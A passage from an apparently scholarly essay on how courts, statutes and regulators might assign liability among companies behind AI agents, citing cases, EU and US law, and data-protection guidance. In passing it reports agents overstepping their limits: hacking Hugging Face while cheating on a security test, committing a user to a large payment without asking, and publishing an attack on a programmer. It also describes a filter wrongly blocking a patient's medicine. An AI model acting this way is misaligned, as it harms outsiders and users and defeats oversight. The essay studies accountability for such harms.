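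The tribunal based its decision on how Air Canada presented the chatbot to the public and on the airline's failure to take care. It did not need to ask who had trained the model or who could have corrected it, and it did not decide whether an outside supplier might share the blame. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, its approach helps an outsider, because she can show what she read on the airline's website even if she knows nothing about the companies behind it.

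Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop and had disguised the agent's visits as ordinary use of Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity maintained that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access she has.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, also of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer-access laws by entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month.

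Chesney's preliminary finding depended on whether a customer can give an agent permission to enter a site whose owner objects, not on whether Perplexity or the user had more control over the shopping. But she attributed the access to Perplexity, the platform operator, even though a user had chosen the task and supplied the password. A court can therefore examine the conduct of other parties even when the user has authorised what the agent does.

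### California's bar on blaming the AI

In these cases judges applied laws written without AI agents in mind, but some newer statutes address AI directly. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The three verbs describe what a party did, so a company cannot avoid the statute by calling itself a mere technology provider in its contracts. But the statute only removes a defence. The plaintiff still has to prove her claim, and a defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than someone else. If the refund agent wrongly rejects a refund claim, the shop and the platform operator cannot blame the software's independence, but they can still blame each other, and the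 statute contains no test for deciding which of them is responsible.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Deployers, the professional users, must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight, among other duties. The Act generally treats hiring software as high-risk. A company in Workday's position would usually be the provider, and the employers using its software would be deployers.

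The definition of provider is only partly functional, because it depends on whose brand is on the system as well as on who developed it. A company that commissions a system from a contractor and sells it under its own name is the provider, even if the contractor made every technical decision. This helps regulators and customers, who can identify a brand more easily than they can find out who did the engineering.

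Under Article 25, another party can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent that its supplier sells for drafting emails and summarising documents, then writes instructions that make the agent rank job applicants. Because the employer has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, it becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, even though it may have written only a page of instructions. The original supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical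 access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

This rule follows who decided how the system is used more closely than who has technical control over it. The employer chose the new use, but the supplier may still host the model, update it and be able to block ranking requests. The rule also gives contracts some influence. A supplier that excludes high-risk uses in advance does not have to hand over documentation. The Act also recognises contracts that allocate the provider's obligations differently when the only change is a new brand name, but not when a party modifies the system or changes its purpose.

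The Act's roles determine who must comply and who faces a regulator, but not who compensates an injured person. In data protection law, by contrast, an injured person can also claim compensation from whoever meets the functional test for a controller.

### The manufacturer's control

The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to pay compensation for harm from defective products, without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The directive applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write its rules into national law.

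The 1985 directive generally allowed a manufacturer to defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. That defence made sense for products such as ladders, but a software company can change its product every week after the sale. The new directive therefore uses the concept of the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification or the addition of a component, including a software update. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

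Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages a home's heating. An update makes the agent overheat the boiler, and someone is burned. The company cannot escape liability by proving that the agent was safe when sold, because the update was within its control. The same applies if the company could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not. The directive thus counts reserved control as well as actual control, which goes further than the American employment rules that give an unused power less weight.

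If another company substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available, that company is liable as a manufacturer. As under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the role because of what it does to the product. But the directive is stricter about contracts, because a company cannot use a contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. A disclaimer such as "Customer is solely responsible" would have no effect against that person.

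The directive lets individuals claim only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If an agent erased someone's family photographs, that person could have a claim. The directive does not cover a rejected job application, a lost discount on an air fare or a wrongly refused refund, so it would not have helped the plaintiffs in the Workday and Air Canada cases.

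### Two bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive deployers' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

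Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill's premise is that professionals with this information can judge the output and should be responsible for relying on it. That premise is more plausible for a lawyer who reads a draft contract before sending it than for one whose agent files documents overnight.

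## The argument for extending functional tests to AI agents

None of these cases and statutes contains a general rule for deciding which of the companies behind an AI agent must answer to an outsider. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no legal regime yet apportions responsibility along the whole chain, from the model provider to the employee who reviews the agent's work. The case for filling this gap with a functional test runs as follows:

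1. Outsiders never agreed to the contracts behind an AI agent.
2. The party with more bargaining power can use those contracts to move responsibility away from itself.
3. Those with practical influence over an agent are in the best position to prevent harm.
4. Courts can establish from evidence who had that influence.
5. Responsibility should therefore follow influence.

### Consent and bargaining power

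The customer with the broken kettle never accepted the platform's disclaimer, so it cannot take away her rights. This is ordinary contract law and the most secure part of the argument. But her lack of consent does not show that any particular company owes her anything, and it is compatible with a rule that makes only the shop responsible. Some people harmed by agents also did agree to something. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in her care. The argument from lack of consent is much stronger for the patient.

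Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in a footnote to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the company that deploys it is mainly a matter for contract law, because both are probably corporations that can negotiate before any harm occurs or settle afterwards. Their example is Microsoft, which built a Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. This is a fair account of how two large companies share a loss, but it does not help an outsider whose only defendant has run out of money, as happened to the garment workers in *Zheng*. It also does not describe a small shop that clicked "accept" on a set of terms. Burgess, who would leave most responsibility with the user, concedes that people often give such terms little thought and may have agreed to them long ago.

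A vendor could also reply that it charges less because the customer takes the risk, and that a customer who wants more protection can buy insurance. This is a reasonable defence between the shop and the platform operator, at least if the shop understood the risk and had alternatives. The outsider, however, received no discount. Unequal bargaining power is a reason to protect the small user, but the outsider's complaint would be just as strong if the two companies had bargained as equals, because equals can also agree to leave the liability with whichever of them has fewer assets.

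### Influence over the step that failed

Employers answer for their employees partly because they can train, correct and dismiss them. Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that control and benefit are also reasons to hold a corporation responsible for its algorithms. But a party can influence a system without being able to prevent a particular mistake. The model developer shaped how the refund agent reasons but has never seen the shop's returns policy. The shop could replace an outdated policy in a minute, although it cannot retrain the model.

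*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an incident that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman chose the goal but did not choose or see the commitment. Whoever designed the agent could have made it ask him before promising money. The premise therefore holds only for influence over the step that went wrong. This limit resembles the stage-by-stage approach in *Fashion ID*.

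Assigning responsibility by practical control also protects people who had little influence. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes two opposite errors. In Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", the manufacturer could not foresee what the system did and the user could not control it, so neither is liable. In Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", people blame the nearest human for a decision over which she had little practical control. An employee who has to approve 400 refunds an hour is in that position, and a functional test gives her a defence. The test cannot always close the responsibility gap, because sometimes nobody had influence over the step that failed.

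### Proving influence

It is harder to prove who influenced an AI agent than who signed a contract. An outsider usually cannot see the instructions, settings and logs that would show who did what, and the people who judge the evidence may blame the wrong party.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each read two of four short stories in which generative AI had contributed to unintended harm, such as a loss of data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the victim or the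 user.

Part of the shift is arithmetic, since the shares still had to total 100%. But the result suggests that a juror who thinks "the AI did it" will not necessarily hold the company that ran it responsible. The participants read summaries and saw no logs, so the experiment shows more about how people judge with little evidence than about whether anyone can prove influence.

AI agents can leave better evidence than people do. Yao would make the log of the exchange between user and agent the main evidence, because it can show where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also notes that designers can make agents record their activities automatically, but warns that an agent's recorded reasoning may not match how it actually operated. That weakness matters less for proving who had influence over the agent than for explaining its decision.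 To find out who could have capped the size of a refund, a court needs the settings, permissions and update history, and can ignore the model's account of its reasoning. The record should also cover the human reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that the reviewer becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures, unless the record shows what she was able to see.

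Access to these records is a separate problem, which legislation can reduce. The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A statute could similarly presume that a company was able to change a setting if it refuses to disclose who could.

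### Why influence and not something else

Even if this argument is right, a legislature might prefer to hold responsible whoever profits from the agent, whoever can insure most cheaply, or whoever the victim can most easily find. Herbosch doubts that AI needs a new liability regime. His economic analysis concludes that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, needs only targeted changes.

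He may be right about much of the harm, and a functional test can work within ordinary tort law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the particular defendant owed her a duty of care. When several companies are behind an agent, the main dispute may be which of them owed that duty. Practical influence is a good reason to find a duty, but a weaker guide to how much each company should pay. The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that a company with real influence over the step that caused the harm should not be able to defeat an outsider's claim by pointing to a contract. This conclusion also avoids much of Bobek's objection that a wide test makes everyone responsible.

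### The limits of the analogy

Judges look past contracts in data protection and employment cases because particular statutes give them a test to apply. European data protection law uses the phrase "determines the purposes and means", and American wage law uses "to suffer or permit to work". Farmworker Justice's *Enforcing Fair Labor Standards in the Modern American Sweatshop* (2012) points out that most other federal laws, and the common law, do not use the wage-law definition.

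The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992) shows how much such words matter. Robert Darden had sold insurance only for Nationwide for eighteen years. After Nationwide ended the relationship and he began selling for its competitors, it refused to pay his retirement benefits. He could sue under the federal pensions statute only if he had been an "employee". An appeals court had devised a test to suit the statute's purpose, which depended partly on whether he had lacked the bargaining power to avoid the forfeiture clause. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test. The statute gave "employee" no special meaning, so the justices applied the common law of agency, which gives great weight to the right to control the work. Darden cited *Rutherford*, but that case concerned a statute with the words "suffer or permit", which the pensions statute lacks.

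An American judge therefore needs a legal basis for looking past the contracts behind an AI agent. Judge Lin had one in *Mobley* because the discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's "agent". No similar wording covers software that deletes a supplier's records. The argument for functional tests is stronger when addressed to a legislature, which can enact such wording.

The two bodies of law also protect particular groups, such as workers whose employers can dictate terms. The victims of AI agents have no such position in common. They include a shop's customer and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face does not need the protection that a low-paid worker needs. Like the customer, though, it had no part in running the agents that harmed it. This supports a rule that two companies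 cannot sign away a third party's rights, but it does not justify giving these victims every protection that workers have.

Wage and data protection statutes already impose duties, such as paying overtime or having a lawful ground for using data, and the functional test only identifies who owes them. For AI agents, consumer law supplies the duty when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, and defamation law may supply it when an agent publishes a false statement. Where no law makes the harm wrongful, an outsider has no claim, even with proof of who controlled the agent.

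### The agent as a worker with several employers

One way to apply employment law to AI agents is to treat the agent as a worker and the companies behind it as possible joint employers. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's harms as it would be for a human employee's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) attributes a similar test to the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would identify an AI agent's principal by a party's involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly.

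This comparison explains how several companies can be responsible for one act. The shop assigns the refund task, the platform operator sets the procedure and the developer trained the model, much as a hotel and its cleaning contractor may divide an employer's functions between them. The comparison also covers unexpected mistakes, because an employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if it supervised her well.

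Yao uses the comparison to limit the user's responsibility. When the user decides the goal and the agent decides the steps, the user is much like a customer who hires an independent contractor, and such a customer is often not liable for the contractor's mistakes. For an agent that drifts from its task, Yao draws on the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee who abandons the job for a "frolic" of his own. Yao combines this rule with strict product liability, so the victim might still have a claim against the agent's manufacturer.

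The comparison fails because the workers in *Zheng* and *Salinas* claimed their own unpaid wages, whereas an AI agent earns nothing and the claimant is someone it has harmed. The relevant rule is vicarious liability, under which employers are liable for injuries their employees cause to others. Courts generally decide those cases under the common-law control test, which is narrower than the test in the wage statute. The test in *Zheng* is broad because of that statute, so citing the case to make a platform operator liable to outsiders applies the test without its statutory basis.

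Some of the employment factors also have no sensible equivalent for AI agents. One model may serve millions of customers at once, so it hardly matters whether it works mainly for one of them. Because software is not a person, as DeMott insists, nobody can recover a loss from it or make it more careful by threatening to dismiss it.

### The user as a dependent business

The other way is to put a small user in the worker's place. A two-person shop may handle all its returns through one platform, which sets the price, writes the terms, changes the model and can close the account. A business can depend on another company in this way. According to the law firm Lewitt Hackman, a New York board found in *Matter of Baez* that the franchisees of Jan-Pro, a janitorial company, were its employees, so Jan-Pro owed unemployment insurance contributions on what it had paid them.

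Dependence helps explain why it seems unfair to make the shop "solely responsible" for outputs it could not inspect or correct. It might also justify a court in refusing to enforce the shop's indemnity for a loss that the platform operator's update caused. But Jan-Pro paid its franchisees, whereas the shop pays the platform and sells it no labour. Many users are also not dependent; a bank, for example, can negotiate terms, hire engineers and move to another supplier.

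A more serious weakness is that the shop's dependence has nothing to do with the customer with the broken kettle. If it excused the shop, she would lose the defendant she can most easily find. Control is a better guide to whom she can sue. The shop's dependence is better considered when the companies dispute who finally pays.

### The incentive to stop supervising

If control creates liability, a company can reduce its liability by controlling less. Suppose the platform operator is considering a feature that holds unusual refund decisions until its staff have checked them. The feature would catch many wrongful refusals, but in a later lawsuit it would also be good evidence that the operator controlled refunds. A cautious lawyer might advise against it, and also against the alerts and safety tests that would show the operator knew about a problem.

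Kolt objects to a simple application of agency law, under which liability for an agent's wrongs depends on the degree of control over the agent. Quoting an earlier scholar, Oliver, he warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The incentive to give up control may be stronger with AI agents than with human ones. Customers buy AI agents partly to avoid supervising them, so an operator that supervises less could save on staff, please its customers and improve its legal position.

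Franchising provides some evidence that companies think this way. HR Dive reported that a lawyer advised franchisors not to answer franchisees' specific questions about discrimination law during training, because doing so might count as control. A restaurant owner who asked whether she could lawfully reject an applicant would then get no answer from her franchisor.

Survey evidence is less clear. Oxford Economics' *Potential Consequences of the NLRB Joint Employer Rule* (2023), a report for the franchise industry's trade association, covers the broad rule that the NLRB was then preparing. It asked franchisees how they expected their franchisors to respond:

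- 22% expected more control over their operations.
- 21% expected franchisors to keep their distance and give less support.
- 20% expected no change.
- 38% did not know.

These were predictions about a rule that never took effect, from members of an association with an interest in the outcome. But the even split is plausible. Supervising less makes sense only for a franchisor that can escape liability by doing so, and one that expects to be liable whatever it does has a reason to supervise more closely.

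American courts have already faced a version of this problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019) explains. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's allegedly defamatory message. The court emphasised that Prodigy controlled its message boards through screening software and "Board Leaders" who removed posts. A federal court had earlier held that CompuServe, another early service, was not liable for messages on its boards.

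Representative Chris Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward", and in 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which broadly protects online services from liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate it. This stopped the law from penalising services for exercising control, but only by removing most of their liability for users' posts. People defamed by a user can still sue that user, if they can find him, but they usually can't sue the service.

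### Counting powers that a company has not used

Kolt suggests allocating liability instead by each actor's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. The evidence would include an actor's access to information such as safety test results, its power to alter the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. An operator would gain nothing under this approach by leaving out the checking feature, because it could have included the feature.

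A test based on the ability to prevent harm is close to a functional test that counts powers a party holds but does not use. Assigning responsibility by resources is more questionable. It helps ensure that the victim gets paid, but a company's wealth does not show that it was involved in the harm. It would also give companies a reason to run their riskiest agents through subsidiaries with few assets. Resources are a better basis for deciding who must carry insurance.

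Negligence law offers another answer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt also discusses, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies this idea to AI. An agent that books a holiday needs less supervision than one that draws up plans for a public library and orders the materials, because it could do less harm. The claimant still has to show that the company had a duty to supervise the agent, and the company's power to do so is an obvious reason to impose one.

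If courts count a company's power to control an agent even when the company has never used it, the platform operator could face a claim with or without the checking feature. It therefore has no legal reason to leave the feature out. American judges and agencies have long disputed how much weight unexercised control deserves in employment cases. The incentive argument favours giving it substantial weight for AI agents, because a company can often add a software safeguard for all its customers at once.

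A company determined to avoid responsibility might actually give up control by selling an agent that it cannot update, monitor or switch off. Few hosted services could work this way, because the operator needs those powers to fix faults, stop abuse and collect payment. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download does give up most of those powers, so under a functional test it would be responsible mainly for choices it made before release.

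The main problem with counting unused powers is that it could make many companies responsible for the same harm. If an agent pays out money it should have kept, the model developer could have closed the operator's account, the cloud host could have shut down the server, and the payment service could have blocked the transfer. If any such power were enough, all three would be responsible, and they could protect themselves only by monitoring every customer's business. A court could limit this by counting an unused power only if the company could have used it against this kind of harm at reasonable cost and without stopping lawful activity. That would normally exclude the cloud host, but companies would have to wait for later judgments to learn what counts as reasonable.

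### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a party pay for certain kinds of harm without proof that it was careless. If a statute made platform operators strictly liable for all harm their agents caused, an operator could not escape liability by supervising its agents less. It would supervise them whenever supervision cost less than the harm it prevented. People harmed by an agent would not have to prove who had influenced each step it took.

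Existing product liability law is less strict than this. Under the European Union's directive, the claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally imposes strict liability. That would make it easier to hold a developer liable without asking who supervised the agent.

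If a careful company's agent causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, the company must pay under full strict liability. It may also be the responsible party under a functional test, but it would owe nothing if its only duty was to take reasonable care.

Strict liability and functional tests also differ when a statute makes the wrong party strictly liable. If only users were liable, the shop would have to pay for refunds that went wrong because of the platform operator's update, whereas a functional test could hold the operator liable. Strict liability requires lawmakers to decide in advance who should pay in the typical case. That is easier for self-driving cars than for general-purpose agents, which different users configure in different ways.

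*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would base a strict liability law for AI agents on England's Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is generally liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. For other animals, liability depends partly on whether the keeper knew that particular animal was dangerous. By analogy, a user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for what followed. The paper acknowledges that if an agent misbehaves only occasionally and at random, its user may not know it is dangerous.

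### The Harvard proposal: dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard developed a broader comparison with animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) traces it to medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and sought to eliminate wolves. Legal History Miscellany (2018) notes that the medieval English did not put animals on trial, though people elsewhere in Europe did.

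The Harvard framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. A system is domesticated to the extent that an identifiable person or company can control it and answer for it. Most of the examples below come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), an interview with Weinstock.

| Class | Example | Harvard proposal | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
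| Pomeranian: low danger, clear owner | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner is responsible | The owner, and any other company with enough influence |
| Pit bull: high danger, clear owner | A system that prioritises emergency patients | The owner is responsible, under closer regulation | The same parties as for a low-risk system with the same controls |
| Fox: low danger, no clear owner | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Largely tolerated | Whoever gave the agent its freedom to publish, if anyone can find them |
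| Wolf: high danger, no clear owner | An agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet | New rules to identify or restrain such agents | Whoever set the agent running or could have stopped it, and possibly nobody |

When a system has a clear owner, the two approaches mostly agree about who is responsible. The Harvard proposal also assesses danger, which functional tests do not, and that assessment is a sensible basis for requiring safeguards or insurance. But the proposal does not establish which of several companies is the owner. When New York City's chatbot wrongly told businesses that they could take a share of workers' tips, the proposal's framework assigned responsibility to the companies or agencies behind the chatbot. A functional test would help determine which of them was responsible.

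The approaches differ most over agents that seem to have no owner. The fox example appears to be the incident Yao describes, which a software maintainer reported in February 2026. The agent did have an operator, who reportedly allowed it to write code, respond to other programmers and publish blog posts. He gave it few instructions and did not review the attack before it appeared. If courts count unused powers, he is an obvious defendant, and calling his agent a fox would reward him for not watching it. Farrar likewise presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI had built the agents and was testing them.

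Weinstock also expects harder cases. Thousands of agents might pass work to one another until nobody can connect the harm to a person, or an agent might keep running long after its owner has forgotten it. Under a functional test, nobody may then have real influence, or the victim may be unable to identify whoever does. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could block any agent that doesn't carry its owner's name, as a dog's collar does. He also raises the possibility of incorporating AI systems in some form so that people could sue them.

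*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people cannot perfectly monitor or control their AI agents. It therefore proposes placing agents in limited-liability companies, whose human owners could lose the value of their stake, and suggests that governments may eventually have to make this compulsory for capable agents. Victims could then claim against the company without proving that any person had controlled the agent, but they could recover in full only if the company had enough assets.

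## What counts as control over an AI agent

A functional test can assign responsibility for an AI agent only if courts know which powers over the agent to look for. In the employment cases, courts looked for familiar powers, such as setting pay and giving orders. An AI agent is controlled mostly through settings, permissions and software, and several companies each hold part of that control.

### Ten powers and who holds them

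The table relates each power to the tests in data protection and employment law. "Essential means" are decisions about which data to use, whose data it is, how long to use it and who can access it. "Reserved control" is a right to control that a party holds but may never have used. "Dependence" here is how much one business relies on another to operate.

| Power | Usual holder | What it is evidence of |
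|---|---|---|
| Training and built-in refusals | Model developer | Actual control over the agent's general behaviour; regulators differ on whether it determines the means |
| Model updates | Model developer, though some platform operators can choose a version | Actual control by the developer; dependence of a customer that cannot refuse them |
| Usage policies | Model developer and platform operator | Reserved control, through the right to suspend an account |
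| System instructions | Platform operator, with additions by the user | Actual control; also purposes or essential means, if they state what to collect and why |
| Choice of tools | Platform operator offers them, user connects them | Essential means, if a tool determines whose data the agent reads or who receives it |
| Credentials and spending limits | User grants them, tool provider enforces them | Essential means for access to data; actual control over payments |
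| Approval steps | Platform operator builds them, user switches them on | Actual control if someone reviews the action, reserved control if someone could |
| The goal | User | Purposes |
| Monitoring | Platform operator and model developer; the user sees part | Actual control if it leads to intervention; a separate purpose if a company studies the data for itself |
| Stopping a run | User and platform operator; the developer can cut off the model | Reserved control until someone uses it |

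These are only the usual holders of each power. A shop that builds its own agent on a downloaded model has nearly all ten powers, while a consumer using a ready-made shopping agent may be able to do little more than set the goal, limit spending and stop the agent.

Tool providers have more control than their small place in the table suggests. Software usually reaches an outside service through an API, a fixed set of requests that the service will accept. If a payment service rejects any refund larger than the original price, the agent cannot refund more than that, however badly the model reasons. Desai and Riedl (2026) say in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that such technical limits are arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent. But an API can only block requests it receives, so it cannot prevent an agent from wrongly refusing a refund, because the agent then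 sends no request.

### How the Spanish and British regulators assign roles

In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published a 71-page guide for organisations that use agents, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It treats an agent as a means that a controller has chosen for handling personal data. To find the role of each outside service the agent uses, the controller asks what role the same service would have if an employee had dealt with it. The guide's examples produce these results:

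- A service that receives no personal data and cannot link the request to a user, such as one that gives opening hours, has no role in data protection law.
- A service that handles personal data on the controller's behalf, such as a translation service or a hosted language model, is a processor.
- A business that supplies personal data from its own records, such as a car-hire firm asked for an employee's bills, is a separate controller.
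- A company that provides the whole agent as a service is a processor, as far as it handles data for the customer's purposes.

The comparison with an employee works well for the car-hire firm, which keeps the same records whoever asks for them, but less well for a company that provides the whole agent. The AEPD also expects the controller to decide when each component's updates go into use, ideally with a way to reverse them. A shop that rents an agent often cannot do that, because the supplier updates the software for all its customers at once. Under the guide, the controller should check a service's terms beforehand and consider alternatives. That helps only if at least one suitable supplier lets the shop control updates.

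Under the guide, the controller must decide how much the agent may do alone in each use, justify that decision with evidence and document it. The design should require human approval before sensitive steps, including irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Because the controller sets the limits of the agent's autonomy, it cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

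The AEPD describes a minimum safeguard called the "Rule of 2", adapted from browser security. An agent may process untrusted material, have access to sensitive information, or act without supervision, but it should never do all three at once. The refund agent breaks this rule if it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' records and sends money unsupervised. The shop could restrict the agent's access to customers' records, and the platform operator could hold payments for approval. Either step would prevent the agent from combining all three, so both companies have some control over that risk.

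Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* summarises the Spanish position as separating execution, which an agent can perform, from responsibility, which stays with the organisation. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that assigning duties to the controller does not establish whether a particular action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. Even if the shop is clearly the controller of its customers' data, a court would still have to find out why the agent refused the refund.

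In January 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents that lists the division of controller and processor roles along the supply chain among the new risks. According to Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*, a copy of the press release, dividing these roles becomes harder when several companies provide different parts of a system. The report does not resolve this difficulty. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance.

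In its main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO rejects two excuses. It states that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It also accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but observes that they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. Members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent, so suppliers must make sure that it suits their customers and those customers' tasks.

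The ICO had gone further in 2024, when it consulted on generative AI generally. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* argued that a developer's decisions during training can determine much of how a model will process data once a customer uses it. This applies mainly to "closed" models, which customers reach through the developer's service and cannot inspect or fundamentally change. After the consultation, the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* concluded that developers of closed models are unlikely to be mere processors when customers deploy those models, and are more likely to be joint controllers.

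Technology companies and trade bodies objected that customers decide why and how to use a model, so the developer is only a processor. One company thought joint control would create confusion and preferred contracts with defined roles. A trade body warned that the stronger party might push its obligations onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position, adding that joint controllers need not share every duty and that a contract cannot override the facts. It received only 16 responses, which are weak evidence of how common any of these arrangements are.

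The two regulators start from the same definition of a controller but would probably disagree about a supplier that rents out an agent built on its own closed model. The Spanish guide treats the supplier as a processor, while the British analysis points to joint control. They differ partly because the Spanish guide doesn't cover model development. The European Data Protection Board's distinction between essential and non-essential means supports the Spanish answer where the shop renting the agent can choose which records it opens and how long it keeps them. The supplier's training of the model affects how well the agent understands a complaint, but the shop still decides whose complaints it reads. Where the supplier has fixed those choices for every customer, the British answer is more convincing.

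A supplier's role is easier to assign when it uses the data for its own purposes, because it is then a controller. Some respondents told the ICO that developers could use a customer's data to improve their own models and remain processors, because the customer would benefit too. The ICO rejected this argument.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) announced on 4 December that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The DPC told them this would breach the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. It was also concerned about people who write to someone with a connected agent, because they probably do not know the agent exists. These people are outsiders to the arrangement, and the user who connected the agent would not have made the decision to train models on the messages.

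### Stop buttons, filters and defaults

Suppose an employee of the shop can pause the refund agent at any time but has never done so. The shop then has reserved control. In *Russmedia*, unused rights counted against the marketplace, while the US Labor Department gives them less weight. For an agent, the weight of a stop button should depend largely on whether anyone could have used it in time. A run may last only seconds, and the employee may not notice a wrongful refusal because it looks like any other email.

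The AEPD's criteria for effective human supervision include the authority to change the result, the skill to judge it, the right information and enough time for each decision. At the first wrong refusal, the employee has neither the information nor the time. After a month of complaints she has both, so the shop should answer for the decision to leave the agent running.

The platform operator may be able to install a "circuit breaker", which halts an agent automatically when it detects a defined anomaly, such as an endless loop or access to an unusual amount of data. Unlike a button, it doesn't need anyone to be watching. An operator that could easily have added one has reserved control even over very fast runs, but only for problems that software can recognise.

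A safety filter that the customer cannot turn off gives the developer actual control over whatever the filter blocks. Suppose a pharmacy's agent handles repeat prescriptions, and the developer's filter wrongly blocks a patient's request as drug misuse, so she goes without her medicine. The pharmacy could not have changed the filter, though it could have provided another way to order. If the agent instead sends the medicine to the wrong address, the filter is irrelevant. Treating the filter as control over the whole agent would penalise developers for adding safeguards.

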